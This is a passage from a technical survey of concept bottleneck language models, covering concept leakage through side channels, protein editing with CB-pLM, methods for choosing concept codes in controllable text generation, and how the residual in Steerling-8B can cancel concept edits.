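One classifier's failure does not show that the information is gone. Sun and colleagues do not report a test with a new classifier. Their own classifier is linear, whereas Elazar and Goldberg's had a hidden layer. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) explains why a linear check may be too weak for a language model even though the model's final layer is linear.

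Their argument can be put in terms of two unnamed units, each with a value of +1 or −1. Suppose that the two values are equal in sports stories and different in world news, and that all four combinations are equally common. The linear classifier with the lowest loss then gives every text a 50% chance of being about sport, so both adversarial losses are as low as they could be with no information present. But the final layer chooses among many words, and it can assign one to each combination:

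| Units | Topic | Word with the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | sport | goal |
| −1, −1 | sport | coach |
| +1, −1 | world | minister |
| −1, +1 | world | treaty |

The score for "goal" is the sum of the two values, the score for "minister" is the first value minus the second, and the scores for the other two words are the negatives of these. Each score is linear, yet the highest-scoring word always reveals the topic. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this cannot happen when the final layer chooses between only two outcomes, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of words. Their result shows that such a leak is possible but does not show that CB-LLM has one.

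High steering success is indirect and inconclusive evidence that any remaining leak through the side channel is weak. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) found that correcting concept values could improve classifiers even when their side channel still carried the concepts.

More recent work on concept erasure, which removes an attribute from a model's internal vectors, has not made adversarial training reliable. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) again recovered part of the supposedly removed attributes with a suitable classifier. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, do without an adversary. Their encoder turns an internal vector x into a smaller description z, and a decoder rebuilds x from z and the concept value c. Training minimises

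reconstruction error + λ × statistical dependence between z and c

The measure of dependence is zero only if z and c are fully independent, so it also captures nonlinear patterns like the one in the table. To steer, a user keeps z and gives the decoder a different c, so z is effectively a side channel. Simai and colleagues prove that the separation is complete if the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of c. In practice, training on limited data only approximates these two conditions. The proof also assumes that everything else in the text is independent of the concept, which is rarely true of topics, since "referee" is more likely in sports news and "ceasefire" in world news.

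Another option is to penalise the use of the side channel itself. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures how often a classifier's answer stays the same when the side channel's content no longer depends on the input. Classifiers trained only for accuracy relied on the side channel even when the concepts were sufficient for the task. Penalising this reliance made them respond better to edited concepts. A text generator cannot reduce this reliance much, because it needs the side channel for almost every word.

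Debot and Marra also point out that a linear final layer can only add up the effects of separate concepts, so if the right answer depends on a combination of them, the side channel has to supply that combination. A linear layer lets users predict an edit's effect, but it can also make the model depend more on the side channel's units, which users cannot read.

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that replacing a wrong concept value with the true one can make predictions much worse, even if the side channel carries almost exactly what the concepts leave out. This happens because the final predictor has learned to combine the side channel with the concept layer's usual mistakes, and a correction changes only the concept values. Training on fully corrected examples did not reliably prevent harm when users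 corrected only some concepts. Adding a penalty for every correction that raised the loss greatly reduced that harm.

### A protein model with 718 concepts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string with one letter for each amino acid. A masked language model learns from such strings by filling in hidden letters. Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, added a concept layer to such a model and called the result CB-pLM. They trained versions with 24 million, 150 million, 650 million and three billion parameters. CB-pLM uses 718 concepts, a much longer list than any in CB-LLM, though Madsen and colleagues have since used far more.

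The concept layer reads a vector that summarises the whole protein and predicts one value per concept for the protein as a whole. It multiplies each value by a short vector learned for that concept, and the results together form what Ismail and colleagues call the known embedding. For each hidden position, another small network produces an unknown embedding, which carries the details of that position. A linear layer turns the two embeddings into a score for every possible amino acid at that position.

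Ismail and colleagues separate the known from the unknown with the orthogonality loss from the image generators instead of an adversary. The other two losses measure errors in the hidden amino acids and in the concept values, and are not computed for concepts for which a protein has no label. During training, the linear layer receives true concept values, as in Koh and colleagues' independent scheme. This prevents leaks through the decimals of predicted values, but not through the unknown embedding. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that some concept information can remain in that embedding and that better separation methods are needed.

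The weights of the linear layer mostly agree with biochemistry. The three amino acids with aromatic rings have high weights for aromaticity, and the acidic ones have negative weights for electric charge. But tryptophan, the heaviest amino acid, has a negative weight for molecular weight, probably because of how often it occurs in the training data. The weights describe statistical associations, which may not match a concept's definition.

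A model's weights for a concept can also show in advance that an edit will fail. Ismail and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty model by putting aromaticity on an unsuitable scale. Its weights for that concept were almost zero, and editing the concept had no effect.

Perplexity here measures how well a model predicts hidden amino acids, from 1 for perfect prediction to 33 for guessing at random among all 33 symbols. Ismail and colleagues measured it on 10,000 antibodies. ESM2 and LBSTER are ordinary protein models. C-pLM and CC-pLM, the baselines for the editing experiments, receive concept values as part of their input.

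| Model | 24 million | 150 million | 650 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBSTER | 8.20 | 2.97 | – | – |
| ESM2 | – | 4.84 | 3.41 | 3.01 |
| C-pLM | 4.57 | 2.62 | – | – |
| CC-pLM | 4.07 | 2.74 | – | – |
| CB-pLM | 4.29 | 3.20 | 2.48 | 2.50 |

CB-pLM predicts better than ESM2 at every size they share. Compared with LBSTER, it is much better at 24 million parameters and slightly worse at 150 million. The table shows no sign that the concept layer seriously harms prediction, but the layer's effect cannot be isolated because only the two baselines are certain to have been trained on the same data.

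### Editing a protein

An edit starts by choosing which amino acids the model may replace. To raise aromaticity, for example, it should hide the ones that lower it most. The direct method is to hide one position at a time and see how the predicted concept value changes, but that requires a separate run for each. Ismail and colleagues approximate the answer for every position from a single run:

effect of an amino acid ≈ (its vector − the mask's vector) · gradient of the concept value

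The gradient measures how the predicted value changes when that position's vector changes slightly. In a test on 50 proteins, edits that used this estimate were about 95% as effective as edits that used the direct method and twice as effective as edits at random positions. The procedure then hides 5% of the protein and sets the concept to its highest or lowest value, and the model fills in the hidden part.

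The main experiment covered 14 properties, such as charge and molecular weight. For each property, Ismail and colleagues tried to raise the value in the 10,000 proteins where it was lowest and lower it in the 10,000 where it was highest. CB-pLM moved the property in the requested direction almost every time, over 15% more often than the two baselines, and its average change was about three times as large.

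Part of that advantage over C-pLM comes from the choice of positions. C-pLM does not predict concept values, so it had to hide amino acids at random. If choosing good positions doubles the effect of an edit, as in the smaller test, CB-pLM's lead over C-pLM would shrink from threefold to about 1.5 times without that benefit. CC-pLM is the fairer comparison because it does predict concept values and used the same selection method. However, it also receives those values as input, so it could learn to copy them instead of inferring them from the protein. That would make its choice of positions less reliable.

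Choosing extreme proteins probably made the task easier for every model, since even typical replacements would tend to move an extreme value back toward the average. In a harder test, the models had to change two properties in turn, charge and GRAVY (an index of how strongly a protein repels water). CB-pLM moved both in the right direction 94% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance, and beat the next best model by 34%. Larger versions predicted amino acids better but did not give better control.

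Edits also changed properties they were not meant to change. Ismail and colleagues measured all 14 properties after each edit and found that they tended to change together much as they do in natural proteins. Such side effects would be a fault when editing a face, but some are unavoidable in a protein, because replacing an amino acid to alter the charge at one pH will usually alter it at another.

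They also redesigned siltuximab, an approved antibody drug with a large water-repelling patch on its surface, to lower its GRAVY with at most five changes. CB-pLM came second to LaMBO-2, a model trained specifically to optimise that index, and its designs were among those that disturbed the antibody's predicted surface properties least. All these results come from computation, not laboratory tests.

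### Checking an edit in proteins and in text

GRAVY is the average of fixed scores for a protein's amino acids. Isoleucine scores 4.5 and arginine −4.5, so replacing one isoleucine with arginine in a chain of 200 lowers the index by 9/200, or 0.045. Anyone can check such an edit exactly, as with the substructures of molecules. CB-LLM's sport stories have no such formula, and their score depends on a classifier. Bing and Shao found that the RoBERTa classifier can score degraded text too highly.

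A property that is easy to calculate is also easy to change without a language model. One baseline in the siltuximab experiment inserted random water-attracting amino acids, and its designs were among the most disruptive to the antibody's surface. Preserving everything else is the difficult part, and there is no exact test for it. In the main experiment, Ismail and colleagues estimated how natural a protein was from the probability another language model assigned to it, much as Sun and colleagues used perplexity to judge fluency.

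Only 14 of the 718 concepts can be computed from the sequence. The other 704 are database labels, such as a protein's function, location in the cell or species. The threefold gain and the 94% therefore apply to about 2% of the list. To test edits toward human and rice proteins, Ismail and colleagues had to train a species classifier, which was 98% accurate on real sequences. They set the species concept to ten times its normal maximum, and the classifier assigned most of the new sequences to the requested species.

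## Choosing concept values for a requested output

To steer their models, Sun and colleagues set a concept unit to 100, and Ismail and colleagues set a protein's species concept to ten times its normal maximum. An experimenter can pick a single number by hand, but this doesn't work when each concept is a vector. A user who asks for a negative, past-tense review of a Mexican restaurant has named three attributes, but the generator may need more than a hundred numbers, and it has only learned to respond to numbers like those it received in training.

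Even choosing a single number for a classifier takes some care. Koh and colleagues used the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training scores, a choice they called ad hoc. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) explains how this choice can backfire when an edit to one concept also shifts related ones. Suppose the 95th percentile for "red wing" is 3, but the network has already given a photograph a score of 4. A user who confirms that the wing is red then lowers the score to 3, and the score for "red tail" falls with it. An extremely high value is also harmful, because it shifts the related concepts so far that the photograph has little effect on their scores.

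Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore pick the value that makes the known answer most likely, but only within a confidence region around the network's prediction. In the earlier example, "red wing" had a mean score of −1.4 and a variance of 4, so a 95% region runs from about −5.3 to 2.5. The probability of "present" keeps rising with the score, so there would be no best value without the region. With it, the rule picks the upper edge, 2.5.

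### A generator that needs 128 numbers

Bing and Shao studied the same problem in text generators with four attributes. The encoder, one of three parts of their model, runs a review through a frozen language model and averages the internal states into one vector. Four small networks, one per attribute, each turn that vector into a sub-vector of 32 numbers, and a linear classifier predicts the attribute from it. The four sub-vectors form the concept code z.

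The injector feeds the code into every layer of the generator:

new state = (1 + s(z)) × old state + b(z)

Here s and b are learned functions of the code, and the multiplication is entry by entry. Both start at zero, so training begins with an unaltered language model. The generator is a pretrained model with frozen weights and small trainable additions called LoRA adapters.

During training, the generator learns to reproduce the review the encoder has just read, one word at a time. Other losses train the four classifiers and push the sub-vectors for different attributes toward right angles with each other. Reproducing a review is easier if the code also contains information about its wording and content, so training the generator this way encourages leakage.

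The main dataset, Fyelp, contains restaurant reviews labelled for sentiment, the writer's gender, tense and one of five cuisines, which makes 40 combinations. Separately trained classifiers check the generated reviews, and the score is the average accuracy over the four attributes. Guessing gives 50% each on sentiment, gender and tense, and 20% on cuisine, for an average of 42.5%.

### Three ways to get a code

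When a user requests attributes, there is no review to encode, so the code must come from another source. Bing and Shao compared three sources on the same trained models.

Classifier inversion searches for a code that the model's own concept classifiers assign to the requested attributes:

minimise over z: the sum, over attributes, of cross-entropy(classifier's prediction from its sub-vector, requested value)

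Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the requested value. The search starts from the classifier's weights for that value and runs for 50 steps.

Reference encoding runs the encoder on an existing review that has the requested attributes. It is useful as a comparison but not in practice, because the user would need to have such a review already.

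Label prediction uses a small extra network g that takes the requested labels c and outputs a code. After the main model is finished, g is trained to minimise

average over training reviews of ‖g(labels of the review) − code of the review‖²

The best prediction under a squared error is the mean, so g learns the average code for each combination of labels. Fitting it takes less than a minute. (Bing and Shao call g a prior.)

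### Why the search leaves the training data

One invented attribute with a one-number code shows what is wrong with the first objective. Suppose positive reviews have codes around 0.8 and negative ones around −0.8, each group with a standard deviation of 0.6. Over all reviews, the mean is then 0 and the standard deviation 1. Let the classifier's probability of "positive" be 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so that the cross-entropy for a positive request is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ):

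| Code z | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

The loss keeps falling as the code increases, even above 3, where there are hardly any training reviews. Because the loss has no minimum, the search stops only when it runs out of steps.

Adding a penalty of β × z², where z is the distance from the overall mean in standard deviations, discourages codes far from the training data. When β is 0.1, the minimum is at z = 1.2, well within the range of positive reviews. When β is 1, the minimum moves to 0.2, where the classifier gives only a 55% probability that the review is positive. A strong penalty therefore keeps the code realistic but weakens the effect of the request. Measuring the distance from the mean of the positive reviews instead avoids most of this conflict, and puts the minimum at 0.85 when β is 1.

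When the sub-vector has 32 numbers, the classifier's output for a two-valued attribute depends on only one weighted sum of them. The loss leaves the rest of the sub-vector undetermined, even though the generator uses all of it.

### What happened to the text

The table gives accuracy in percent. The researchers kept one combination out of training: negative reviews of American restaurants, written by men in the present tense.

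| Generator | Classifier inversion, 39 training combinations | Reference encoding, held-out combination | Label prediction, held-out combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 43.0 | 47.6 | 55.2 |
| GPT-2 Medium, 355 million | 46.9 | 49.8 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 41.5 | 63.8 | 76.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 45.3 | 60.9 | 64.2 |

Classifier inversion stays within five points of chance on all four, even though it has the easier task of producing combinations seen in training. Bing and Shao don't use its score on the held-out combination because their evaluation failed there. The outside classifiers tend to label garbled text "negative", "male" and "present", which happen to be three of the four requested attributes. The Llama model scored 64% this way, although its text had a perplexity of about 1,180 and the right cuisine only 5% of the time.

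One GPT-2 text produced by inversion consists almost entirely of the words "class", "kids" and "special". Bing and Shao also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, judge 20 texts from each source. It rated none of the inversion texts as fluent reviews, compared with 16 from reference encoding and all 20 from label prediction.

The inverted codes were far from the training data. Bing and Shao measured each code's distance from the centre of that data in standard deviations, scaled so that an ordinary review's code scores about 1. Inverted codes scored 3.3 on the small GPT-2 and 3.7 on Llama, while predicted codes scored 0.5 and 0.6. Predicted codes are also atypical, since they are closer to the centre than an ordinary review's code, but the generator evidently works well with them.

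The injector then magnified the problem. In the Llama model, an inverted code changed the internal state by 3.3 times the state's own size in the first layer and by 85 times in the sixteenth. On average, the changes were 40 times as large as those from reference encoding. In the small GPT-2 they were only 2.7 times as large, but its accuracy was also near chance, so the size of the change evidently does not determine how badly control fails.

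More searching did not help. Bing and Shao tried three step sizes and up to 1,000 steps on the small GPT-2, and accuracy stayed between 41.9% and 47.0%. Even 50 of the smallest steps, which cannot move the code far, gave 42.5%. The starting code was therefore probably poor, and the outward drift in the one-number example can be only part of the explanation.

### Partial repair

Distance penalties raised accuracy well above chance. These figures are for combinations seen in training, with the best β for each penalty:

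| Source of the code | GPT-2, 124 million | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier inversion | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| With penalty, distance from overall mean | 57.5 | 52.9 |
| With penalty, distance from mean for the requested value | 60.7 | 52.7 |
| Random draw from a learned distribution of codes | 57.2 | 70.0 |
| Label prediction | 67.7 | 81.7 |

On GPT-2, the first penalty also cut perplexity from about 130 to about 20. Accuracy peaked at a β of 0.1 and fell as β rose further, as in the one-number example. Another penalty did not pull codes toward the centre, because it applied only to numbers more than two standard deviations from the mean. It still added about nine points on both models, which is good evidence that leaving the training range causes much of the failure.

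It is less clear why label prediction does even better. Bing and Shao argue that it removes noise. In GPT-2 Medium, codes for reviews with the same four labels have an average standard deviation of 0.43 in each number, while the means for different label combinations vary by only 0.33. A single review's code therefore carries more information about that review than about its labels. Drawing a random code from a learned distribution brings back this review-specific detail, which would explain why it does worse than predicting the mean.

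They tested the idea by averaging the codes of several reviews with the same labels. On the small GPT-2, one review gave 61.5%, 64 gave 63.7% and 256 gave 68.1%, about the same as label prediction. The improvement fits their explanation, but the jump from 64 to 256 is odd because averaging 64 codes already shrinks random variation to an eighth, leaving little for the other 192 to remove. The same jump appeared when they trained the model on half of the combinations, but they ran the 256-review setting only once each time.

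### Combinations missing from the training data

A system with many attributes rarely has training texts for every combination. In *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024) built the test that Bing and Shao used. Its easier version withholds one combination from training. A harder version withholds half of the combinations, split so that attribute pairs common in one half are rare in the other.

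All the methods tested did worse on missing combinations. CTRL, a 2019 method that puts the requested labels in front of the text, fell on average from 77.8% to 70.0% in the harder test. *Seen to Unseen* (2023) had found a similar drop in dialogue, where CTRL's accuracy on the type of utterance fell from 43% to 34%.

Label prediction can handle a missing combination if attributes have roughly separate effects on the code. The network can then add the usual shift for "negative" to the usual shift for "Mexican", even if the two never appeared together in training. Such sums explain between 32% and 48% of the variation in the codes, and much of the rest is detail about individual reviews. For comparison, Bing and Shao used the average code of the nearest combination in the training data. This worked as well as label prediction for combinations seen in training. It was 3 to 10 points worse for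 missing ones, but it is a weak baseline there because the borrowed code has at least one attribute wrong.

With half of the combinations missing from training, label prediction scored 55.9% on the small GPT-2, 69.5% on Llama and 60.5% on Qwen, while classifier inversion scored 48.5%, 50.8% and 52.8%. Bing and Shao regard this comparison as fair and free of the problem with the single held-out combination, but it may still overstate how well inversion works. On the half seen in training, inversion scored only 40.1%, 34.5% and 34.8%, and its average across the two halves is between 42.6% and 44.3%, almost exactly chance. The most likely reason it scored higher on the missing half is that this half happens to contain more of the attributes that the outside classifiers choose for garbled text. If so, the real gap between the methods is wider.

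Label prediction is much better than inversion, but it isn't the best way to control these attributes. The strongest method of Zhong and colleagues, Meta-CTRL, trains CTRL to cope with recombined attributes. At each step it makes a trial update on one batch, measures the loss on a batch that mixes the same attributes differently, and counts both losses in the real update. On GPT-2 Medium, which both studies used, the scores were:

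| Method | One combination missing | Half missing |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| Meta-CTRL | 68.7 | 65.8 |
| Label prediction | 61.5 | 59.5 |

Even plain CTRL, which has no concept layer, did better. The figures are not perfectly comparable, because Zhong and colleagues average over 40 choices of the missing combination and 10 ways of splitting the data in half, while Bing and Shao use one of each. Bing and Shao's generated text was more fluent, with about a third of Meta-CTRL's perplexity. The billion-parameter Llama model beat Meta-CTRL by seven points, but it is about three times the size of GPT-2 Medium.

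### Editing one attribute at a time

A concept layer should let a user change the sentiment of a review while keeping its cuisine. Bing and Shao tested this by replacing a single sub-vector in one review's code with that of another review. The generated text had all four intended attributes only 6.3% of the time with Llama and 4.7% with Qwen, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. They do not claim from this result that the code is interpretable.

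The model's own classifiers could not have revealed this failure. Each one uses only its own sub-vector, so replacing the sentiment sub-vector cannot change the predictions for cuisine, gender or tense. The generator combines all four sub-vectors, and nothing in its training required it to treat them separately.

### The Yelp comparison and the limits of the result

To compare their method directly with CB-LLM, Bing and Shao trained a version with sentiment as its only attribute, using the same eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the same RoBERTa classifier as judge. Label prediction succeeded 96.4% of the time, against 95.0% for CB-LLM. The lead is small, and the judge is too unreliable for it to mean much. The judge scored classifier inversion at 91.6%, although those texts had a perplexity of 432, compared with 17 for reference encoding. It classified every text meant to be positive as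 positive, and a different sentiment classifier scored inversion at exactly 50%.

Inversion also failed on Amazon product reviews with two attributes. For attribute combinations seen in training, the small GPT-2 produced the right topic out of six 20% of the time with inversion and 74% with label prediction. But no test on real text had more than four attributes, and none with several attributes used a model above 1.5 billion parameters.

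All these models also use a vector code that alters every layer of the generator. In CB-LLM, by contrast, the named unit feeds only the final layer, so the effect of a high value cannot grow from layer to layer. A search can also work if it is constrained, as in the image editor of Kulkarni and colleagues, which keeps the edited state close to the original.

Ordinary language models have a similar weakness when a user steers them by adding a direction to their internal states. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) found that success rises and then falls as the direction is added more strongly. *Why Steering Works* (2026) attributes the damage to states that leave the region seen in training, and *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) uses a diffusion model to move such states back. The model of Madsen and colleagues may carry the same risk, since steering it also adds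 a learned concept direction to the hidden state.

### From a sentence to concept values

Label prediction works only for attributes that have labels. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a one-sentence description instead. Its language model, Mancelle-3B, has a separate control input with 844 units, each described in words. One way to find values for a new concept is to take the difference between each unit's average activity in texts with the concept and in texts without it, but this requires example texts for every concept.

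Choosing the units whose descriptions best match the user's sentence fails almost completely. The resulting values had a cosine similarity of only 0.03 to those derived from examples, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Evidently, the units with the best-matching descriptions are not the ones that are active in suitable texts. Castillo and colleagues then trained a correction on other concepts, which raised the similarity to 0.41 for concepts it had not been trained on.

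Concept values from a sentence gave nearly the same control as values from examples. When an attacker added optimised inputs to suppress the concept, values from examples scored 1.06 out of 2 for the concept and values from a sentence scored 0.97, each 81% of its score without the attack. To steer, Castillo and colleagues blend the requested values with those the model predicts for the next stretch of text, so the request does not have to supply the whole code.

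## Pretraining a language model with a concept module

Sun and colleagues added their concept layer, with at most 14 named concepts, to an already trained language model. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, with a concept layer from the start. It has 33,732 named concepts and was trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens. Its concept layer includes a residual that can cancel an edit completely, depending on how the software treats it.

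Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in one by one, beginning wherever it is most confident, then moves on to the next block. Like the protein models, it learns by filling in masked tokens. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because a concept usually spans several words, and a diffusion model can work on several positions at once.

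### A library of machine-made concepts

Training at this scale needs concept labels for the whole corpus. Madsen and colleagues built a labelling system called Atlas, which starts from 6.6 million documents cut into 44 million short chunks. The language model Mistral-Small described each chunk with free-form tags, producing about 14 million different ones. A clustering program sorted these into 80,000 groups, putting "missing pet" and "missing dog" in the same group. Mistral-Small rated how coherent each group was, and about 17,000 failed. It then named the rest, and a further step merged near-duplicates. Nearly all the resulting concepts are topics. Only about 80 describe tone, and 46 more cover references to demographic groups and matters relevant to alignment.

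A smaller model learned from these examples and labelled the full corpus of about 11 billion chunks. Its labels are noisier than the original tags. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means a concept is weakly present and 3 means it is moderately present, Mistral-Small rated the original tags 3.62 on average and the smaller model's labels 2.94.

Annotators also checked the names. For each of 100 concepts, they saw only the words that were unusually common in chunks with that label. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and noise in 17%. In a second round covering 34 concepts, annotators rated how well different names fitted the same words. The Atlas names scored 3.98 out of 5, names written by other annotators scored 3.50, and the names of similar but wrong concepts scored 2.72 or less. The Atlas names therefore suit the labelled text reasonably well, but the study did not test whether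 the trained model's units respond to what the names describe.

### Splitting a token's score

At each position, the last layer of the network produces a hidden state h, a vector of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model passes h straight to its linear output layer. Steerling-8B first writes the state as a sum:

state = named part + unnamed part + residual

For the named part, the model predicts a value between 0 and 1 for each named concept, multiplies it by a direction it has learned for that concept, and adds up the results. The unnamed part works in the same way but uses 101,196 concepts that have no labels. In the final version, only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones count at any position. The residual is whatever is left over:

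residual = h − named part − unnamed part

Because the output layer is linear, each token's score splits into the same three parts. As an invented example, suppose the model is completing a letter about a rented flat and gives the word "lease" a score of 5.0. The concept "tenant-landlord law" has a value of 0.9, and its direction adds 2.0 to the score per unit, so it contributes 1.8. The other named concepts contribute 0.7, the unnamed ones 2.1 and the residual 0.4.

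This split is always exact only because of how the residual is defined. Even if we replaced every concept direction with a random vector, the residual would make up the difference and the parts would still add up to 5.0. To measure how much of the score the concepts account for, Madsen and colleagues add up the absolute sizes of the three parts and report the share that belongs to the two concept parts. It was 87.6% for the final base model, the version before any training to follow instructions.

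The 87.6% covers named and unnamed concepts together. In the "lease" example, the corresponding figure would be 92%, but the named concepts supply only half of the score. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), which announced the model's release, reported a similar share, over 84%, as a sign that edits change what the model does instead of nudging a side channel. But the unnamed concepts are themselves a side channel, and the published share does not show how much they contribute.

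### Four losses

The token loss works as in CB-LLM, except that it concerns the hidden tokens instead of the next one.

The concept loss compares the concept values with the Atlas labels. A label applies to a whole chunk and doesn't mark which words express the concept, so the model first combines its values for the hidden tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

chunk probability = 1 − product of (1 − value) over the hidden tokens

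Values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens give a chunk probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The loss is low if this probability is high for labelled concepts and low for all others. Even a value of 0.01 at each of 75 hidden tokens gives a chunk probability of 0.53, so training has to push the values of absent concepts very close to zero. Training also treats every unlabelled concept as absent, although the smaller labelling model may have overlooked it.

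The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed part to equal h minus the named part that the true labels would give. If it succeeded perfectly and the concept values were also right, the residual would be zero. The independence loss penalises correlations between the named and unnamed parts to stop the unnamed concepts from duplicating the named ones, but it detects only linear relationships. Madsen and colleagues consider that sufficient because the output layer is linear. However, the example with two unnamed units and four words showed that a linear layer with many possible outputs can use a pattern that produces no linear correlation.

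Two further measures encourage the model to use its named concepts. Dropout sets random entries of the residual to zero during training, so the model cannot depend on them. The model also uses the true labels in place of its predicted concept values, as in the independent training of Koh and colleagues, every time at first and half the time by the end of pretraining. In a trial with a smaller model, reducing the use of true labels to zero during pretraining did not harm general ability, but the concept directions matched their names much less well. Mistral-Small rated the match based on the tokens each direction promoted most, and the average rating fell from about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5.

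A shorter second phase of 150 billion tokens, called mid-training, then phased out the true labels, because none are available when people use the model. From that point on, the token loss can push extra information into the concept values, which is how leakage arises in jointly trained classifiers. The rating of directions barely changed, from 3.73 to 3.77, but it could not have revealed such a leak because it does not depend on the values.

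### What the module costs

The final base model averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Madsen and colleagues compare it with six open models of similar size, released between 2023 and early 2025, which used two to 16 times as much computation. LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek, the two weakest, averaged 48.2% and 49.3%, while the other four averaged between 60.0% and 67.3%. Most of the lead over LLaMA 2 comes from school mathematics problems, where LLaMA 2 scored 13.1% and Steerling-8B, whose mid-training included a collection of mathematical texts, scored 44.4%. On three tests of everyday reasoning, Steerling-8B scored lowest or second lowest of the seven models.

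These models differ in data, size and design, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the concept module. To measure that effect, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the module on the same data, using both diffusion and ordinary left-to-right models. Each tenfold increase in computation reduced the loss by 11% to 13% without the module and by about 15% with it.

Those rates probably arise because the concept library takes up so much of the smallest models, an explanation Madsen and colleagues also give. The library has the same number of concepts at every size, so it makes up about 89% of the parameters of a model with a ten-million-parameter backbone but only 4% of Steerling-8B. The resulting disadvantage shrinks as models grow, so the rates need not mean that models with a concept module eventually overtake ordinary ones. In earlier experiments, reported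 in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) also found learning curves that almost overlapped, with a small and roughly constant penalty.

There is good evidence that the performance penalty from adding the concept module does not grow over the range tested. Nobody has measured the penalty directly at eight billion parameters, because Guide Labs did not train a matching model without the module. Training Steerling-8B also took about 250 times as much computation as the largest of the small runs. Its loss was 2.72, somewhat worse than the 2.61 predicted from the small runs.

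The residual may be much of the reason that adding a concept module lowers performance so little. Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model without a residual, and it levelled off at about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, compared with 36% for the version with one. However, Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results are compatible if a model needs the residual most during training.

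### When the residual cancels an edit

Suppose a user wants less legal language in the letter and sets "tenant-landlord law" from 0.9 to 0. The named part of the score for "lease" falls by 1.8, from 2.5 to 0.7. What happens next depends on the residual:

| Residual | Named part | Unnamed part | Residual's part | Score for "lease" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 5.0 |
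| Recomputed after the edit | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Held fixed | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Dropped | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0 | 2.8 |

If the software recomputes the residual as h minus the new concept parts, it adds back exactly what the user removed. The three parts still sum to h, so no token's score changes, whatever value the user enters. If the software keeps the residual fixed, the score falls by the full 1.8. Dropping the residual also lets the edit work, but it slightly alters the model even when nobody makes an edit. Without the residual, the score before the edit would have been 4.6.

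By the same algebra, the module does not change an unedited output if the whole residual is included, because the output layer receives h, just as it would without the module. The module can still influence what the model learns during training, when dropout removes parts of the residual and true labels replace some predictions.

The published descriptions do not make clear which version Guide Labs uses. The 2025 design by Ismail and colleagues had no residual, so zeroing or rescaling a value changed the scores directly. Madsen and colleagues note that the sum with the residual equals h, but their steering formulas never change a concept value within that sum. The documentation for *Steerling*, Guide Labs' released software, gives the same three-part sum and describes steering as intervening on concept activations, but it does not specify whether the residual stays fixed after an edit.

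*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes suppressing a concept by removing its contribution at the bottleneck. This implies that the residual does not restore the contribution, or that the software drops the residual, because otherwise the suppression could not change the text.

### Amplifying a concept

To make Steerling-8B write about a concept, Madsen and colleagues do not raise the concept's value. They take its learned direction, scale it to length 1 and add it to the hidden state:

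new state = old state + γ × concept direction

They do this at every masked position and in every layer from a chosen one onward. To edit several concepts at once, they add the directions before scaling. The residual cannot cancel this edit, because h has already changed by the time the model splits it. The model then computes all its concept values from the altered state, and the value of the requested concept may or may not rise.

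The strength γ has to differ between concepts, since some directions affect the output layer more than others. The rule is

γ = τ / (largest rise in any token's score per unit of the direction)

where τ is a target that is the same for all concepts. Suppose that τ is 6. If a unit of the "tenant-landlord law" direction raises its most affected word by 0.5, γ is 12. If a unit of another direction raises its most affected word by 1.5, γ is 4. Either way, adding the direction once to the final state would raise the top word's score by 6. If both concepts had a γ of 4, the top word would rise by only 2 in the first case and by 6 in the second.

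The calibration is based only on the output layer, but the edit starts at an earlier layer. If ten layers each added the direction and nothing else changed, the total shift would be ten times as large. In practice, the layers in between also respond to the altered states, so nobody can calculate the final effect in advance. Earlier layers may also use a different direction for the concept, because the direction is learned from the final state during pretraining.

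Researchers usually steer dense models by the same kind of addition, but they have to estimate the direction from the trained model's internal states. In a model with a concept module, the direction is a named parameter learned during training.

### Suppressing a concept

Suppression combines two edits. The first subtracts the concept's direction from the hidden states, which is amplification with a negative γ. The second changes the token scores themselves:

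new score = old score − s × max(0, token's alignment with the concept)

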